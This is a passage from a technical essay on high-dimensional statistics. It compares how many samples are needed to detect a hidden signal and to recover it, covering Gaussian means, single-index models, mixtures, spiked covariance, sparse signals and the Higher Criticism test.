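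Fano's inequality still applies. In the running example, a candidate at the edge of the cap of radius 1/2 is at an angle of 0.505 radians from the center, so each sample carries at most 0.28 nats. With the same list, reaching an accuracy of 1/8 therefore takes at least about 11,800 samples. For higher accuracy, the required number of samples grows like d/δ instead of d/δ².

The divergence can also shrink much faster as the signal weakens. For a mixture of two Gaussians with an unknown shared covariance, Bui found that it is of order t⁸, where t is the distance of the means from their center. The full result covers mixtures of up to k components. Bui again reduces the noise along the hidden line of means to compensate for their spread, and chooses the positions and weights of the means so that all moments of the data up to order 2k − 1 match those of a plain Gaussian. The moments of order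 2k are the first to differ, by an amount of order t^(2k). The KL divergence is at most of order t^(4k), the square of this difference.

By the same argument as for two components, the error in locating the means is at least of order (d/n)^(1/(4k)), as long as this is below 1. Bui also constructs an estimator that attains this rate.

In general, if the divergence at distance t is of order t^p, an error of t takes at least order d/t^p samples.

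| Problem | Divergence | Samples for error t, at least about | Cost of halving the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sign of ⟨w, x⟩ | t | d/t | 2 times the data |
| Gaussian mean or smooth regression | t² | d/t² | 4 times |
| Two-component mixture, known covariance | t⁴ | d/t⁴ | 16 times |
| Two-component mixture, unknown covariance | t⁸ | d/t⁸ | 256 times |
| Three-component mixture, unknown covariance | t¹² | d/t¹² | 4,096 times |

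With a known covariance, two components first show up as extra variance of order t² along the hidden direction, which gives a divergence of order t⁴. An unknown covariance can hide this extra variance. For d = 10,000 and 100 million samples, ignoring constants, the error for two components is about 0.1 with a known covariance and 0.32 with an unknown one. For three components and an unknown covariance, it is about 0.46. Estimating a Gaussian mean with the same amount of data would give an error of 0.01.

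A flatter divergence means that a given accuracy requires more samples, but the dependence on dimension doesn't change. For any fixed t, every row of the table is proportional to d. Bui notes that in the mixture problem the worst-case error tends to zero exactly when d/n does.

### Labels without noise

As the label noise shrinks, the divergence in regression grows without limit and the lower bound falls to zero. With no noise, the divergence between any two directions is infinite, because a single label can rule out one of them.

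The finite-list argument really does fail here. If y = ⟨w, x⟩ exactly and x is Gaussian, then with probability 1 every candidate on the list predicts a different label. One sample is therefore enough to pick out the true direction, even though the number of candidates has about 2,900 digits, provided the label has unlimited precision. Joshi and colleagues exclude such cases from their framework by requiring the likelihood ratio to have finite variance under the null. They say this ensures enough noise in the labels and rules out fragile algorithms that can beat the usual bounds when the labels are exact.

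If w can be any direction, however, n < d exact labels fix only the part of w in the span of the inputs. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) gives a short proof that this part holds, on average, a fraction n/d of w's squared length. The projections of the d coordinate unit vectors onto any n-dimensional space have squared lengths that add up to n, so they average n/d. Gaussian inputs have no preferred direction, so the expected fraction is the same for every w and therefore equals n/d.

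No estimator can recover the part of w that is perpendicular to all the inputs. Reversing that part gives another unit vector that fits every label exactly and was just as probable beforehand, so any guess about it that raises the overlap with one vector lowers the overlap with the other by the same amount. The best possible average overlap is therefore about √(n/d), which is 0.22 for 500 samples and 0.5 for 2,500, and weak recovery still takes order d samples. Removing the noise makes a difference at n = d, where the equations determine w completely and the error drops to zero, while noisy data leave an error of order d/n.

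A little noise changes which estimator to use. The minimum-norm solution, the shortest coefficient vector that fits all the labels, recovers exactly the projection of w when there is no noise. With noise of variance σ² and n < d, *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* shows that its squared error approaches

ε²(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n)

in high dimensions. The second term grows without limit as n approaches d, because the solution has to bend further and further to fit the noise. If the signal explains half of the variance or less, the minimum-norm solution has a larger squared error than an estimate of zero for every n < d.

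Its direction also gets worse as n approaches d. The same results give its overlap with w. When the signal explains half the variance, the overlap peaks at 0.41 with about 5,900 samples in the running example and then falls towards zero as n approaches 10,000. The simple average of y·x avoids this problem. Its overlap keeps rising and reaches 0.58 at 10,000 samples, because it never tries to fit the labels exactly. (Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the length of the coefficient vector, also avoids the problem if the penalty is well chosen.)

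When n is comfortably above d, ordinary least squares has squared error of about σ²d/(n − d). For n ≥ 2d, this is at most 2σ²d/n, which matches the lower bound up to a constant.

### How much the sample mean recovers

For the Gaussian mean, the sample average is the best estimator at every sample size, and we can compute exactly how well it does. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison give the standard formula for one coordinate. If the unknown mean is drawn from a normal distribution with variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², the smallest possible average squared error after n samples is

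1/(1/τ² + n/σ²)

In high dimensions, a random direction w behaves almost like a vector of independent normal coordinates with variance 1/d. The coordinates of εw then have variance ε²/d, and the noise has variance 1. Adding the errors of all d coordinates gives

ε² × d/(nε² + d)

The factor after ε² is the share of the signal's squared length that remains unknown. The recovered share is nε²/(nε² + d), and the overlap is its square root:

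overlap ≈ √(nε²/(nε² + d))

The average of y·x in regression follows the same curve, with ε² as the share of the label's variance that the signal explains.

The table shows the curve for the running example. The last column is the typical overlap between two directions drawn independently from those still plausible given the data. It equals the square of the first overlap.

| Samples | Overlap of sample mean with w | Angle | Overlap between two plausible directions |
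|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.22 | 77° | 0.05 |
| 2,500 | 0.45 | 63° | 0.20 |
| 5,000 | 0.58 | 55° | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 45° | 0.50 |
| 26,700 | 0.85 | 31° | 0.73 |
| 90,000 | 0.95 | 18° | 0.90 |
| 632,500 | 0.99 | 7° | 0.98 |

The overlap grows gradually with n, with no threshold at which recovery suddenly becomes possible. When n is well below d/ε², the overlap is about ε√(n/d), so quadrupling the data doubles it. Beyond d/ε², the overlap levels off and the squared distance to w falls like d/(nε²).

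The row for 500 samples, a sample size between √d and d, shows that the data can rule out nearly the whole sphere and still leave plausible directions that are almost perpendicular to one another. The plausible directions form a thin ring around the sample mean, at an angle of 77 degrees to it. The part of the sphere within that angle of the sample mean makes up only about one part in 10^106 of the sphere's area, but two plausible directions typically have an overlap of only 0.05.

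Such an estimate is too poor to count as weak recovery, but it can still be good enough for detection on fresh data. With 250 samples, the sample mean has an overlap of only 0.156 with w, but projecting another 250 samples onto it is essentially the two-batch test of Diakonikolas and colleagues, which has error rates of about 11 percent. In general, n samples give a squared overlap of about nε²/d, and detecting a shift along the estimate then takes about d/(nε⁴) fresh samples. The two batches are the same size when n is about √d/ε².

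The curve also shows how far the earlier lower bounds fall short. A distance of 1/8 corresponds to an overlap of 0.992, which the sample mean reaches at about 632,500 samples. The list argument gave a lower bound of 26,700 samples, and the continuous version gave 110,000. Both allow an estimator to succeed half the time with only half the information it needs. They also treat the information in each sample as entirely new, when later samples partly repeat earlier ones.

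We can correct for the repetition by computing the information in all the samples together. Everything the data reveal about w is contained in Z = √n·ε·w plus standard Gaussian noise. The average squared length of Z is nε² + d. Among random vectors with a given average squared length, the Gaussian has the largest entropy, a property that Duchi and Wainwright use in their own proof. Subtracting the entropy of the noise leaves

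I ≤ (d/2)·log(1 + nε²/d)

For small n this is close to the earlier bound of nε²/2, but it grows much more slowly once n exceeds d/ε².

On the other side, a blind guess has an overlap of at least ρ with w only if it lands in a cap whose share of the sphere is at most (1 − ρ²)^((d−1)/2). An estimator that almost always reaches overlap ρ therefore needs about (d/2)·log(1/(1 − ρ²)) nats. Comparing the two expressions, we need 1 + nε²/d to be at least about 1/(1 − ρ²), or

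n ≥ (d/ε²) × ρ²/(1 − ρ²)

This is the overlap curve solved for n. In high dimensions, the lower bound therefore matches the number of samples the sample mean needs, including the constant. For an overlap of 0.5, both are d/(3ε²), or about 3,300 samples in the running example.

### Searching a fine net of directions

Averaging y·x fails for some single-index models, such as those where the label depends only on the square of ⟨w, x⟩. To show that order d samples are still enough, we can try every direction in a net, which is a finite set of directions such that every point on the sphere is close to one of them.

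*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* analyzes such a search for Gaussian inputs and a known relation between the label and the hidden projection. It uses a Hermite polynomial h of some order k about which the label carries information. Let ζ(y) be the average value of h(⟨w, x⟩) among samples with label y. Each candidate v in the net gets a score, the average over the samples of

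ζ(y)·h(⟨v, x⟩)

leaving out samples where this product is extremely large. Apart from a small effect of leaving those out, the expected score is λ²⟨v, w⟩^k, where λ² is the average of ζ(y)² and measures how strong the information is. In linear regression we can take k = 1, and the score is then proportional to the inner product of v with the average of y·x.

For each possible answer ŵ, the estimator works out the scores λ²⟨v, ŵ⟩^k that the candidates v should have if ŵ were correct. It picks the ŵ that minimizes the largest mismatch between these and the computed scores, rather than simply choosing the candidate with the highest score. If all the computed scores are accurate, the true direction w has a small mismatch, so the chosen ŵ does too and must therefore be close to w. When k is even, w and −w give the same scores, so the method recovers w only up to its sign.

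The number of samples needed depends on how many scores must be accurate at once. For one fixed candidate, the chance that the score is off by more than a multiple of √(t/n) is about e^(−t), as long as n is large compared with t. A net with spacing η needs at most (3/η)^d directions. For all their scores to be accurate at once, t has to exceed d·log(3/η), and the largest error is then of order √(d·log(3/η)/n). This error is small once n is a large enough multiple of d.

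The size of the sphere explains both the lower and upper bounds. Every estimator needs order d samples because the sphere contains e^(cd) distinguishable directions, and order d samples are enough for an estimator to search a net of e^(Cd) directions, where C is a larger constant.

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* proves that about d/(λ²η²) samples, up to logarithmic factors, give a squared overlap of at least 1 − η² with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−d). Joshi and colleagues adapt the proof to any rotationally symmetric input distribution. If the label carries a fixed amount of information through some component of fixed order, the search reaches an overlap of 1/2 with order d samples, and a further step raises it to 1 − η with order d/η samples. An overlap of 1 − η means a squared distance of 2η, so the squared error falls like d/n, as in the lower bound.

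Bui's estimator for Gaussian mixtures uses a net for the same reason. It divides the samples into a number of blocks proportional to d. For each direction in the net and each power up to 2k, it averages that power of the projected samples within each block and takes the median of the block averages. A single block's average can be far off, but the median is far off only if at least half the averages are. With this many blocks, that is so unlikely that the medians are accurate for all the exponentially many directions at once. The estimator then searches for a single mixture and covariance that fit all the medians.

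None of these searches is practical. In the running example, the bound on the size of a net with spacing 1/2 is 6^10,000, which has almost 7,800 digits. The search is unnecessary for the Gaussian mean and linear regression, because averaging or least squares estimates the signal quickly. But for some other links, the known fast algorithms that tolerate noise need a number of samples that grows as a higher power of d.

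## Which signals show the gap, and which do not

A single-index model has a detection-recovery gap when the label shifts the average of the hidden projection. If the label changes only the projection's spread, or some finer feature of its distribution, detection and recovery both take order d samples. The generative exponent distinguishes these cases.

### The generative exponent

For Gaussian inputs, and ignoring the label, the hidden projection z = ⟨w, x⟩ is a standard normal variable, so every Hermite polynomial hₖ(z) with k ≥ 1 averages zero. As in the search over a net of directions, let ζₖ(y) be the average of hₖ(z) among samples with label y, and let λₖ² be the average of ζₖ(y)² over all labels.

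Each λₖ² lies between 0 and 1. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* defines the generative exponent k* as the lowest order k ≥ 1 for which λₖ² is not zero. If k* = 1, the label changes the mean of z. If k* = 2, the label leaves the mean of z at zero but changes its variance.

In linear regression, a high label makes a high z more likely, so k* = 1. Here λ₁² is the share of the label's variance that the signal explains. In phase retrieval, a problem from imaging, the detector records the size of z but not its sign. Since z and −z give the same label, the mean of z is zero whatever the label, but a large label means a large z², so k* = 2.

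For an example with k* = 4, let y = z²·exp(−z²). This function rises from 0 at z = 0 to about 0.37 at z = 1, then falls, so a label of 0.2 can come from four values of z, ±0.51 and ±1.59. Given this label, the inner pair has 68 percent of the probability and the outer pair has 32 percent, so z² averages exactly 1, as it does without the label. The average of z² is also 1 at every other label. The fourth moment does change, with z⁴ averaging 2.14 given y = 0.2, compared with 3 for a standard normal variable.

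The exponent doesn't depend on how we code the labels. Suppose y = z³ − 3z. This label is uncorrelated with z, so y·x averages zero and the regression test can't detect the signal. But y is above 2 exactly when z is, and below −2 exactly when z is. If we recode the label as 1 when y is above 2, −1 when y is below −2, and 0 otherwise, the new label has a correlation of 0.51 with z. So k* = 1, and the pairwise test works on the recoded labels. In the running example, it needs about 1,950 samples for error rates of 4 or 5 percent, and it effectively uses only the 90 or so with the most extreme labels.

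An older measure, the information exponent, uses only correlations with the original label and equals 3 here. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* proves that k* is the lowest information exponent we can reach by recoding the label. For a noiseless polynomial link, k* is at most 2, and it equals 2 only if the polynomial is even.

### The overlap formula for one sample

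To see how k* affects detection, we go back to the second moment of the likelihood ratio. For a given label, the density of z relative to the normal curve is a Hermite series with coefficients ζₖ(y). The likelihood ratio of one sample is therefore

L_w = 1 + Σ ζₖ(y)·hₖ(⟨w, x⟩), summed over k ≥ 1

As in regression, only products of terms of the same order survive when we average L_u·L_v under the null model, which leaves

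average of L_u·L_v = 1 + Σ λₖ²·⟨u, v⟩ᵏ

The sum starts at k = k* because all lower terms are zero. With n samples, we raise this expression to the power n and average over random u and v. A typical overlap has size 1/√d, so the leading term makes a difference once n·λ²·d^(−k*/2) is about 1, where λ² is the coefficient at order k*. For k* = 1 and constant λ, this happens when n is about √d.

For k* ≥ 2, we can prove that detection takes at least order d samples. Let S be the sum of all the λₖ², which is finite if the labels contain enough noise. No overlap exceeds 1 in size, so each term is at most λₖ²⟨u, v⟩², and the whole expression is at most exp(S⟨u, v⟩²). Using the normal approximation to the overlap as an upper bound, as before, we get

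C ≤ 1/√(1 − 2nS/d)

for n below d/(2S). A test with both error probabilities at most 1/3 therefore needs at least about 0.26d/S samples. With S = 1 and d = 10,000, that is 2,600, compared with 86 in the Gaussian mean example.

For k* ≥ 3, order d samples are enough for detection, because a search over all directions can find the signal. The typical overlap gives a larger number, order d^(k*/2), which is how many samples fast methods need. Keeping only the low-degree polynomial part of the likelihood ratio removes most of the contribution from rare pairs of nearly equal directions, so typical pairs determine the result.

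### Recover first, then test

The search over directions is a recovery method, and sample splitting turns any recovery method into a test. The statistician computes an estimate ŵ from one batch of samples, then checks on a fresh batch whether the signal appears along ŵ.

For the Gaussian mean, this is essentially the two-batch test. If ŵ has overlap t with w, the projections of the fresh samples on ŵ have mean εt under the planted model. Under the null model, the first batch still produces a direction ŵ, but the fresh samples are independent of it, so their projections have mean zero. With t = 0.5, the signal along ŵ is half as strong as along w, so the test needs 64 fresh samples, compared with 16 when w is known.

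For a single-index model, the statistician averages the score ζₖ(y)·hₖ(⟨ŵ, x⟩) over the fresh samples, with k = k*. The score has mean λₖ²tᵏ under the planted model. Under the null, it has mean zero and standard deviation λₖ. The test therefore needs a constant times 1/(λₖ²t^(2k)) fresh samples, a number that doesn't grow with d. For k = 4 and t = 0.5, this is 256 times as many as for a perfect estimate, so it is worth improving ŵ first.

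With independent samples, detection needs at most the same order of samples as recovery, provided the signal would be detectable if its direction were known. The example by Banks and colleagues of a signal that can be recovered but not detected doesn't contradict this, because it has only one observation and so leaves no fresh data for the test. The test is also quick to compute. Joshi and colleagues use this argument to derive lower bounds for fast recovery from lower bounds for fast detection.

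The table gives the resulting orders for a label with a fixed amount of information at order k*, leaving out logarithmic factors.

| k* | Example | Detection, any method | Recovery, any method | Detection, known fast methods | Recovery, known fast methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear regression | √d | d | √d | d |
| 2 | Phase retrieval | d | d | d | d |
| 3 or more | y = z²·exp(−z²), with k* = 4 | d | d | d^(k*/2) | d^(k*/2) |

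For k* = 4 and d = 10,000, the last two entries are on the order of 100 million samples, while exhaustive search needs on the order of 10,000. There is evidence that no fast method that tolerates noise can do better. Without noise, fast algorithms can do better for some links by searching for exact integer relations, which relies on labels of unlimited precision.

Two sample requirements can grow at the same rate with d and still differ by a constant factor. In noisy phase retrieval, recovery becomes possible at some multiple of d samples, but researchers conjecture that fast algorithms need a larger multiple.

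### Why only first-order information is cheap

Tests for higher-order signals can also add up agreements between pairs of samples. For k = 1, each labeled sample gives a noisy observation of w, which has d coordinates. For k = 2, we replace the input x with the d × d matrix (xxᵀ − I)/√2 and look for a shift along wwᵀ. Under the null model, the inner product of two of these matrices has a standard deviation of about d/√2, or 7,071 in the running example, compared with √d = 100 for k = 1, while the signal in each pair is still at most 1.

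For general k, the test compares arrays of dᵏ entries. The noise in each pair of samples is about d^(k/2)/√(k!), and n samples form about n²/2 pairs, so the test needs on the order of d^(k/2)/λₖ² samples. Even when λₖ² is 1, its largest possible value, the test needs about 500 samples for k = 1, 35,000 for k = 2 and 100 million for k = 4 to reach error rates of 4 or 5 percent.

A pairwise test on an array with dᵏ entries needs about d^(k/2) samples, the square root of the number of entries. Recovery by search needs only order d samples, because the array depends on a direction with d coordinates, however many entries it has. The test therefore needs fewer samples than recovery by search only when k = 1. Third-order information also has odd order, but a pairwise test for it needs about d^(3/2) samples, more than recovery by search.

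### When the first-order part is weak

A label can have a clear higher-order relation to z but only a slight linear trend. Joshi and colleagues analyze this case for any rotationally symmetric inputs. They split each input into its length and direction, and measure the first-order information by ‖ξ₁‖². This quantity plays the role of λ₁², but also counts linear trends that appear only once we know the input's length.

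Detection from the first-order part takes about √d/‖ξ₁‖² samples. For recovery that starts from it, their bound is

d ∨ √d/‖ξ₁‖²

where ∨ means the larger of the two. The gap therefore exists only while ‖ξ₁‖² is much larger than 1/√d, which is 0.01 in the running example. At ‖ξ₁‖² = 0.1, the bounds are of order 1,000 samples for detection and 10,000 for recovery. At 0.01 or below, they coincide. If the higher-order parts offer a cheaper route, the statistician should use that instead.

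The recovery bound is surprisingly low, since reaching a fixed overlap with w from first-order information alone takes d/‖ξ₁‖² samples. With √d/‖ξ₁‖² samples, a weighted average of the inputs has an overlap of only about d^(−1/4) with w, like the sample mean of √d samples in the Gaussian mean model. But higher-order information is much easier to use once we have even a rough estimate of w. Under an extra condition on the link, a second stage can raise the overlap to a fixed value with a sample size of the same order.

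For example, in Gaussian models with k* = 3, the label has no linear relation to z on average over all inputs, only a relation to z³ − 3z. But among inputs of a given length r, the best linear fit to z³ is 3r²z/(d + 2), which cancels the −3z only when r² = d + 2. This leaves a slight positive linear trend for longer inputs and a slight negative one for shorter inputs. Since r² varies by a fraction of about √(2/d) around its mean, ‖ξ₁‖² is of order 1/d, and the bound gives d^(3/2) samples.

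The fast algorithm in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* uses these trends. It first averages the inputs, weighting each by a function of its label and length so that the trends add up instead of cancelling. It then improves the estimate v with fresh samples, using the third-order information along v. The signal in each such round is proportional to the square of the current overlap.

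Suppose d = 10,000 and every round uses d^(3/2)/λ₃² samples, or 1 million divided by λ₃². The calculated overlap is about 0.17 after the first average, 0.45 after one round of improvement and 0.96 after two. The first-order part alone would need far more data to reach 0.96, and the third-order rounds would make no progress if they started from a blind guess with an overlap of 0.01.

The length of an input contains no information about w by itself, but the fast algorithm can need many more samples without it. Scaling all inputs to the same length, a common step in machine learning, removes this information. Joshi and colleagues show that the algorithm then needs order d^(k*−1) samples instead of d^(k*/2). For k* = 3 and d = 10,000, that means of order 100 million samples instead of 1 million. Other fast methods still need only order d^(k*/2) samples, but take longer to run.

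### One dimension

The gap between √d and d vanishes when d = 1. The sixteen samples used to distinguish a mean of 0 from a mean of 1 are also enough to estimate the mean to within 0.5 about 95 percent of the time.

*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) gives a precise result for a problem in auditing AI models, in which an auditor queries a model to find out whether a mix of other models could reproduce its behavior. In the one-dimensional version, the auditor has to decide whether the mean of noisy answers with variance σ² is 0 or γ. This takes order (σ²/γ²)·log(1/δ) queries for an error probability of δ. Estimating the mean to an accuracy of order γ with the same confidence takes the same order of queries.

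The paper concludes that, in the worst case, detecting a unique model is no easier than estimating its parameters. Its proof is one-dimensional, so it doesn't establish this for models with many parameters. Suppose the auditor compares a model with one other model, and their answers differ by a linear function with d unknown coefficients. If the auditor draws the query features from a Gaussian distribution, the difference in answers follows the regression model. If the signal also explains a fixed share of the variance, detection takes order √d queries and estimation takes order d.

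### A shift with random signs

The gap in the Gaussian mean model disappears in any dimension if each sample is shifted by εw or −εw, chosen by a fair coin toss, instead of always by εw. The inner product of two samples then averages zero, because their shifts are as likely to be opposite as equal, so the norm test no longer works.

The second moment shows the same change. For one sample with a fixed sign, the average of L_u·L_v was exp(ε²⟨u, v⟩). Averaging over the signs replaces this by cosh(ε²⟨u, v⟩), which has only even powers of the overlap. Since cosh(a) is at most exp(a²/2), n samples give

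C ≤ 1/√(1 − nε⁴/d)

which stays bounded until n approaches d/ε⁴. For ε = 1 and d = 10,000, the error probabilities of any test on 7,500 samples add up to at least 0.5. With equal signs, the norm test is nearly always right with 1,000.

The remaining signal is extra variance along w. The samples have covariance I + βwwᵀ, with β = ε². Gaussian samples with this covariance follow the spiked covariance model, a standard model for principal component analysis. The largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix can be used to test for the signal, and its eigenvector estimates w up to sign.

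*Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2019) reviews what happens when d and n grow in proportion. The largest eigenvalue can be used to detect the signal, and its eigenvector to recover it, once n exceeds the same threshold, d/β². Below this threshold, the signal doesn't affect the limit of the largest eigenvalue, and the eigenvector's overlap with w tends to zero. For β = 1 and d = 10,000, the threshold is 10,000 samples.

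| Samples | Largest eigenvalue without signal | Largest eigenvalue with signal | Overlap of eigenvector with w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 2.91 | 3.00 | 0.58 |
| 40,000 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 0.77 |

When w is uniform on the sphere, no other method does better. Strong detection and weak recovery are both impossible below the threshold, so the two tasks have the same threshold, including the constant. Ding and colleagues note that, in models of this kind, the two tasks typically become possible together for a given amount of computing time. The Gaussian mean is different because its signal has a first-order part.

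### Recovering the label of each item

Each sample's random sign is also unknown, and a statistician may want to recover it, for instance when the two signs stand for two groups of patients. More samples make it easier to find w, but even someone who knows w exactly can only guess a sample's sign from that sample's projection onto w. With ε = 1, this guess is wrong 16 percent of the time, however many other samples there are.

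*Sample Complexity of Weak-Signal Latent-Variable Models* (Balanov, Bendory and Edidin, 2026) studies a broad class of problems where each observation has its own hidden variable. One example is cryo-electron microscopy, which reconstructs a molecule from noisy images taken from unknown directions. When the signal is weak, it is typically impossible to recover the direction of a single image, but enough images can still reveal the molecule.

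The likelihood ratio can be expanded in powers of the signal strength β, which here multiplies the signal rather than its variance. If the terms up to order r are needed to identify the hidden parameter, estimating it to a fixed accuracy takes at least order β^(−2r) samples. With random signs, the first-order term cancels and r = 2, which explains the factor 1/ε⁴. Halving the signal then multiplies the required number of samples by 16, or by 64 if r = 3. The dimension is fixed in this theory, so r determines how the required sample size grows as the signal weakens, much as k* determines how it grows with the dimension.

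An estimator can match this lower bound only if contributions of different orders don't cancel in a way that makes distant parameters look alike. Once the data have narrowed the parameter down to a small region, a lower order r′ may be enough to distinguish it from nearby values. In that case, reaching a small error η takes the larger of β^(−2r) and β^(−2r′)/η² samples, up to constants.

Hayashida and Sugasawa (2026), in *Information Gap and Feasibility-Aware Inference in Binomial Logistic Mixtures*, analyze the same problem for counts. Each item has a fixed number of yes-or-no trials, and the probability of a yes depends on which of two hidden groups the item belongs to. They compare the true model, including the group labels, with the best model that ignores the groups. The KL divergence between the two models is exactly the sum of two terms: the evidence in an item's count that there are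 two groups, and the information in that count about which group the item belongs to.

When the two groups are close together, the evidence a single item gives that there are two groups is proportional to the fourth power of the distance between them, while the information it gives about its own label is proportional to the square. The evidence from one item is therefore much smaller than the information about its label, but the evidence adds up over items and the information about each label doesn't.

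Suppose 10,000 people each answer 10 yes-or-no questions. Half answer yes to each question with probability 0.55, and the other half with probability 0.45. Each person's answers provide about 0.00225 nats of evidence that there are two groups rather than one, so all 10,000 people provide about 22.5 nats. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard rule for choosing the number of groups, requires about 9.2 nats here, so it will usually find both groups. But the best guess of a person's group is right only 62 percent of the time, because 10 answers provide about 0.05 of the 0.69 nats needed to identify it.

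With probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475, collecting the same evidence takes 160,000 people, and the best guess of a person's label is right only 56 percent of the time. Adding people makes smaller differences between groups detectable, but the smaller the difference, the harder it is to recover individual labels. Asking each person more questions helps with both detection and recovery. With 100 questions per person and the original probabilities, the best guess is right about 84 percent of the time.

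Fitted models can hide this problem in practice. Hayashida and Sugasawa found in experiments that maximum likelihood gave near-certain group assignments far more often than the true model did, by a factor of ten to a thousand when labels were almost unrecoverable. They propose adding a penalty for uncertain labels to BIC. In the survey example, the penalty would be about 195, while the two-group model's net gain on the BIC scale is about 27, so the new rule would select one group. That is sensible if the aim is to classify people, but it would be the wrong answer to whether the population has two groups.

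## Sparse signals: from a gap of powers to a gap of constants

If only k of the d coordinates of w are nonzero, there are fewer directions to choose from, so recovery needs less data. Detection needs as much data as before until k falls to about √d. The two sample sizes therefore get closer as the signal gets sparser, and once k is well below √d, they typically differ only by a constant factor.

### Fewer directions, but the same test

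Suppose the k nonzero coordinates of w all have size 1/√k, with random positions and signs. To count distinguishable directions, we can make all the signs positive, so each direction is a choice of k positions. Two directions that share at most half their positions are at least 1 apart. For d = 10,000 and k = 100, there are about e^557 choices, and each shares more than half its positions with only about e^373 others. The covering argument used for the sphere then gives at least e^184 directions that are all at least 1 apart. Without sparsity, there are at least e^1,440 directions with this spacing.

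In general, log M is of order k·log(d/k), so Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of order k·log(d/k)/ε² samples for recovery, instead of d/ε². A simple estimator that keeps only the largest coordinates of the sample mean achieves recovery with a number of samples of this order.

Sparsity doesn't help the norm test, because the length of the sample mean doesn't depend on how many coordinates share the signal. The test still needs about √d/ε² samples to detect the signal, which is on the order of 100 in the running example. Recovery needs on the order of 2,300 samples for k = 1,000 and 460 for k = 100. At k = √d, recovery needs more samples than detection by only a logarithmic factor.

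When k is above √d, no other test improves on √d/ε² by more than a constant factor. Two random sparse directions have k²/d nonzero positions in common on average, and each contributes 1/k or −1/k to their overlap. The overlap therefore has variance (k²/d)·(1/k²) = 1/d, the same as for two dense directions. When k is well above √d, the directions share many positions, so the overlap is close to normal and the second-moment bound is nearly unchanged. The calculation changes when k is well below √d, because most pairs then share no nonzero positions.

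This result depends on the signs being random. If the statistician knew that all the nonzero coordinates were positive, they could detect the signal by adding up the coordinates of the sample mean. This would take about d/(kε²) samples, which is fewer than √d/ε² when k is above √d.

### The detection boundary

Write k = d^(1−β), so that β is 0 for a dense signal and approaches 1 as the signal shrinks to a few coordinates. From here on, β is above 1/2. Let Z again be √n times the sample mean, so that each coordinate has noise of variance 1. A signal coordinate of Z has a mean of size ε√(n/k). The largest of d pure noise coordinates is about √(2·log d), so we can measure the signal on the same scale:

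ε√(n/k) = √(2r·log d), which means n = 2r·k·log d/ε²

At r = 1, a typical signal coordinate is as large as the largest noise coordinate. But detection is already possible when r exceeds

ρ(β) = β − 1/2, for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for 3/4 < β < 1

As d grows, the error sum of the best test tends to 0 above this boundary and to 1 below it. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, credit the result to Ingster and, independently, to Jin. Ingster and colleagues extended it to regression with Gaussian inputs, where the same formula holds if k·log d is much smaller than √n.

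### Higher Criticism

A test called Higher Criticism works everywhere above the boundary and does not require knowing k or ε. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, trace the name to class notes by the statistician John Tukey. In the notes, a young psychologist runs 250 significance tests and is proud that 11 of them are significant at the 5 percent level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey suggested testing whether the number of significant results is significantly larger than chance would produce.

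Donoho and Jin apply this idea at many significance levels at once. The test has four steps:

1. For each coordinate of Z, compute a p-value, the probability that pure noise would be at least as large.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. For the i-th smallest, p₍ᵢ₎, compare the fraction of p-values up to that point, i/d, with the fraction expected from noise, which is p₍ᵢ₎ itself. The score is √d·(i/d − p₍ᵢ₎)/√(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).
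4. Take the largest score over the smaller half of the p-values, and return "planted" if it exceeds a threshold.

Each score measures, in standard deviations, how many more coordinates lie beyond some cut-off than noise would produce. Under the null model, the largest score grows slowly, like √(2·log log d). In practice, ignoring p-values below 1/d works better, because a single very small one can dominate the maximum. In simulations with 1,000 to 125,000 p-values, Donoho and Jin found that this change lowers the threshold from about 4.7 to between 3.2 and 3.3 for a 5 percent false alarm rate, and from about 30 to 5 for a 0.1 percent rate.

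### Why the test works when no coordinate stands out

Donoho and Jin simulated a million coordinates, of which 1,000 had a mean of 2.04 and the rest were noise. About 20,700 noise coordinates exceed 2.04 by chance, so a typical signal coordinate does not stand out from the noise. The table shows what we would expect at different cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Noise coordinates above it | Extra coordinates due to the signal | Excess in standard deviations |
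|---|---|---|---|
| 2.04 | 20,700 | 479 | 3.4 |
| 3.0 | 1,350 | 167 | 4.6 |
| 3.5 | 233 | 72 | 4.7 |
| 4.08 | 23 | 21 | 4.4 |

At a cut-off of 3.5, the statistician expects 233 coordinates and finds about 305. The excess is strong evidence of a signal, but three quarters of the 305 coordinates are noise, and the statistician cannot tell which ones. A test based only on the largest coordinate does much worse, detecting the signal about 43 percent of the time with a 5 percent false alarm rate. The norm test, which gives all coordinates equal weight, shows an excess of 2.9 standard deviations on the same data. In 100 simulated data sets with nearly the same settings, the Higher Criticism scores with and without a signal were well separated.

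The best cut-off is above the signal's own mean because the noise thins out faster than the signal as we move into the tail. The same reasoning explains the boundary's two parts. At a cut-off of √(2q·log d), with q between r and 1, about d^(1−q) noise coordinates remain, with a standard deviation of d^((1−q)/2), along with d^(1−β−(√q−√r)²) signal coordinates, ignoring logarithmic factors. The excess in standard deviations is therefore d raised to the power

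(1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)²

This exponent is largest at q = 4r, a cut-off of twice the signal's mean, where it equals r − (β − 1/2). It is positive exactly when r is above the first part of the boundary. Setting q above 1 doesn't help, however, because almost no noise lies beyond √(2·log d). For r above 1/4 we therefore use q = 1, and the exponent is positive when √r exceeds 1 − √(1 − β), which gives the second part of the boundary.

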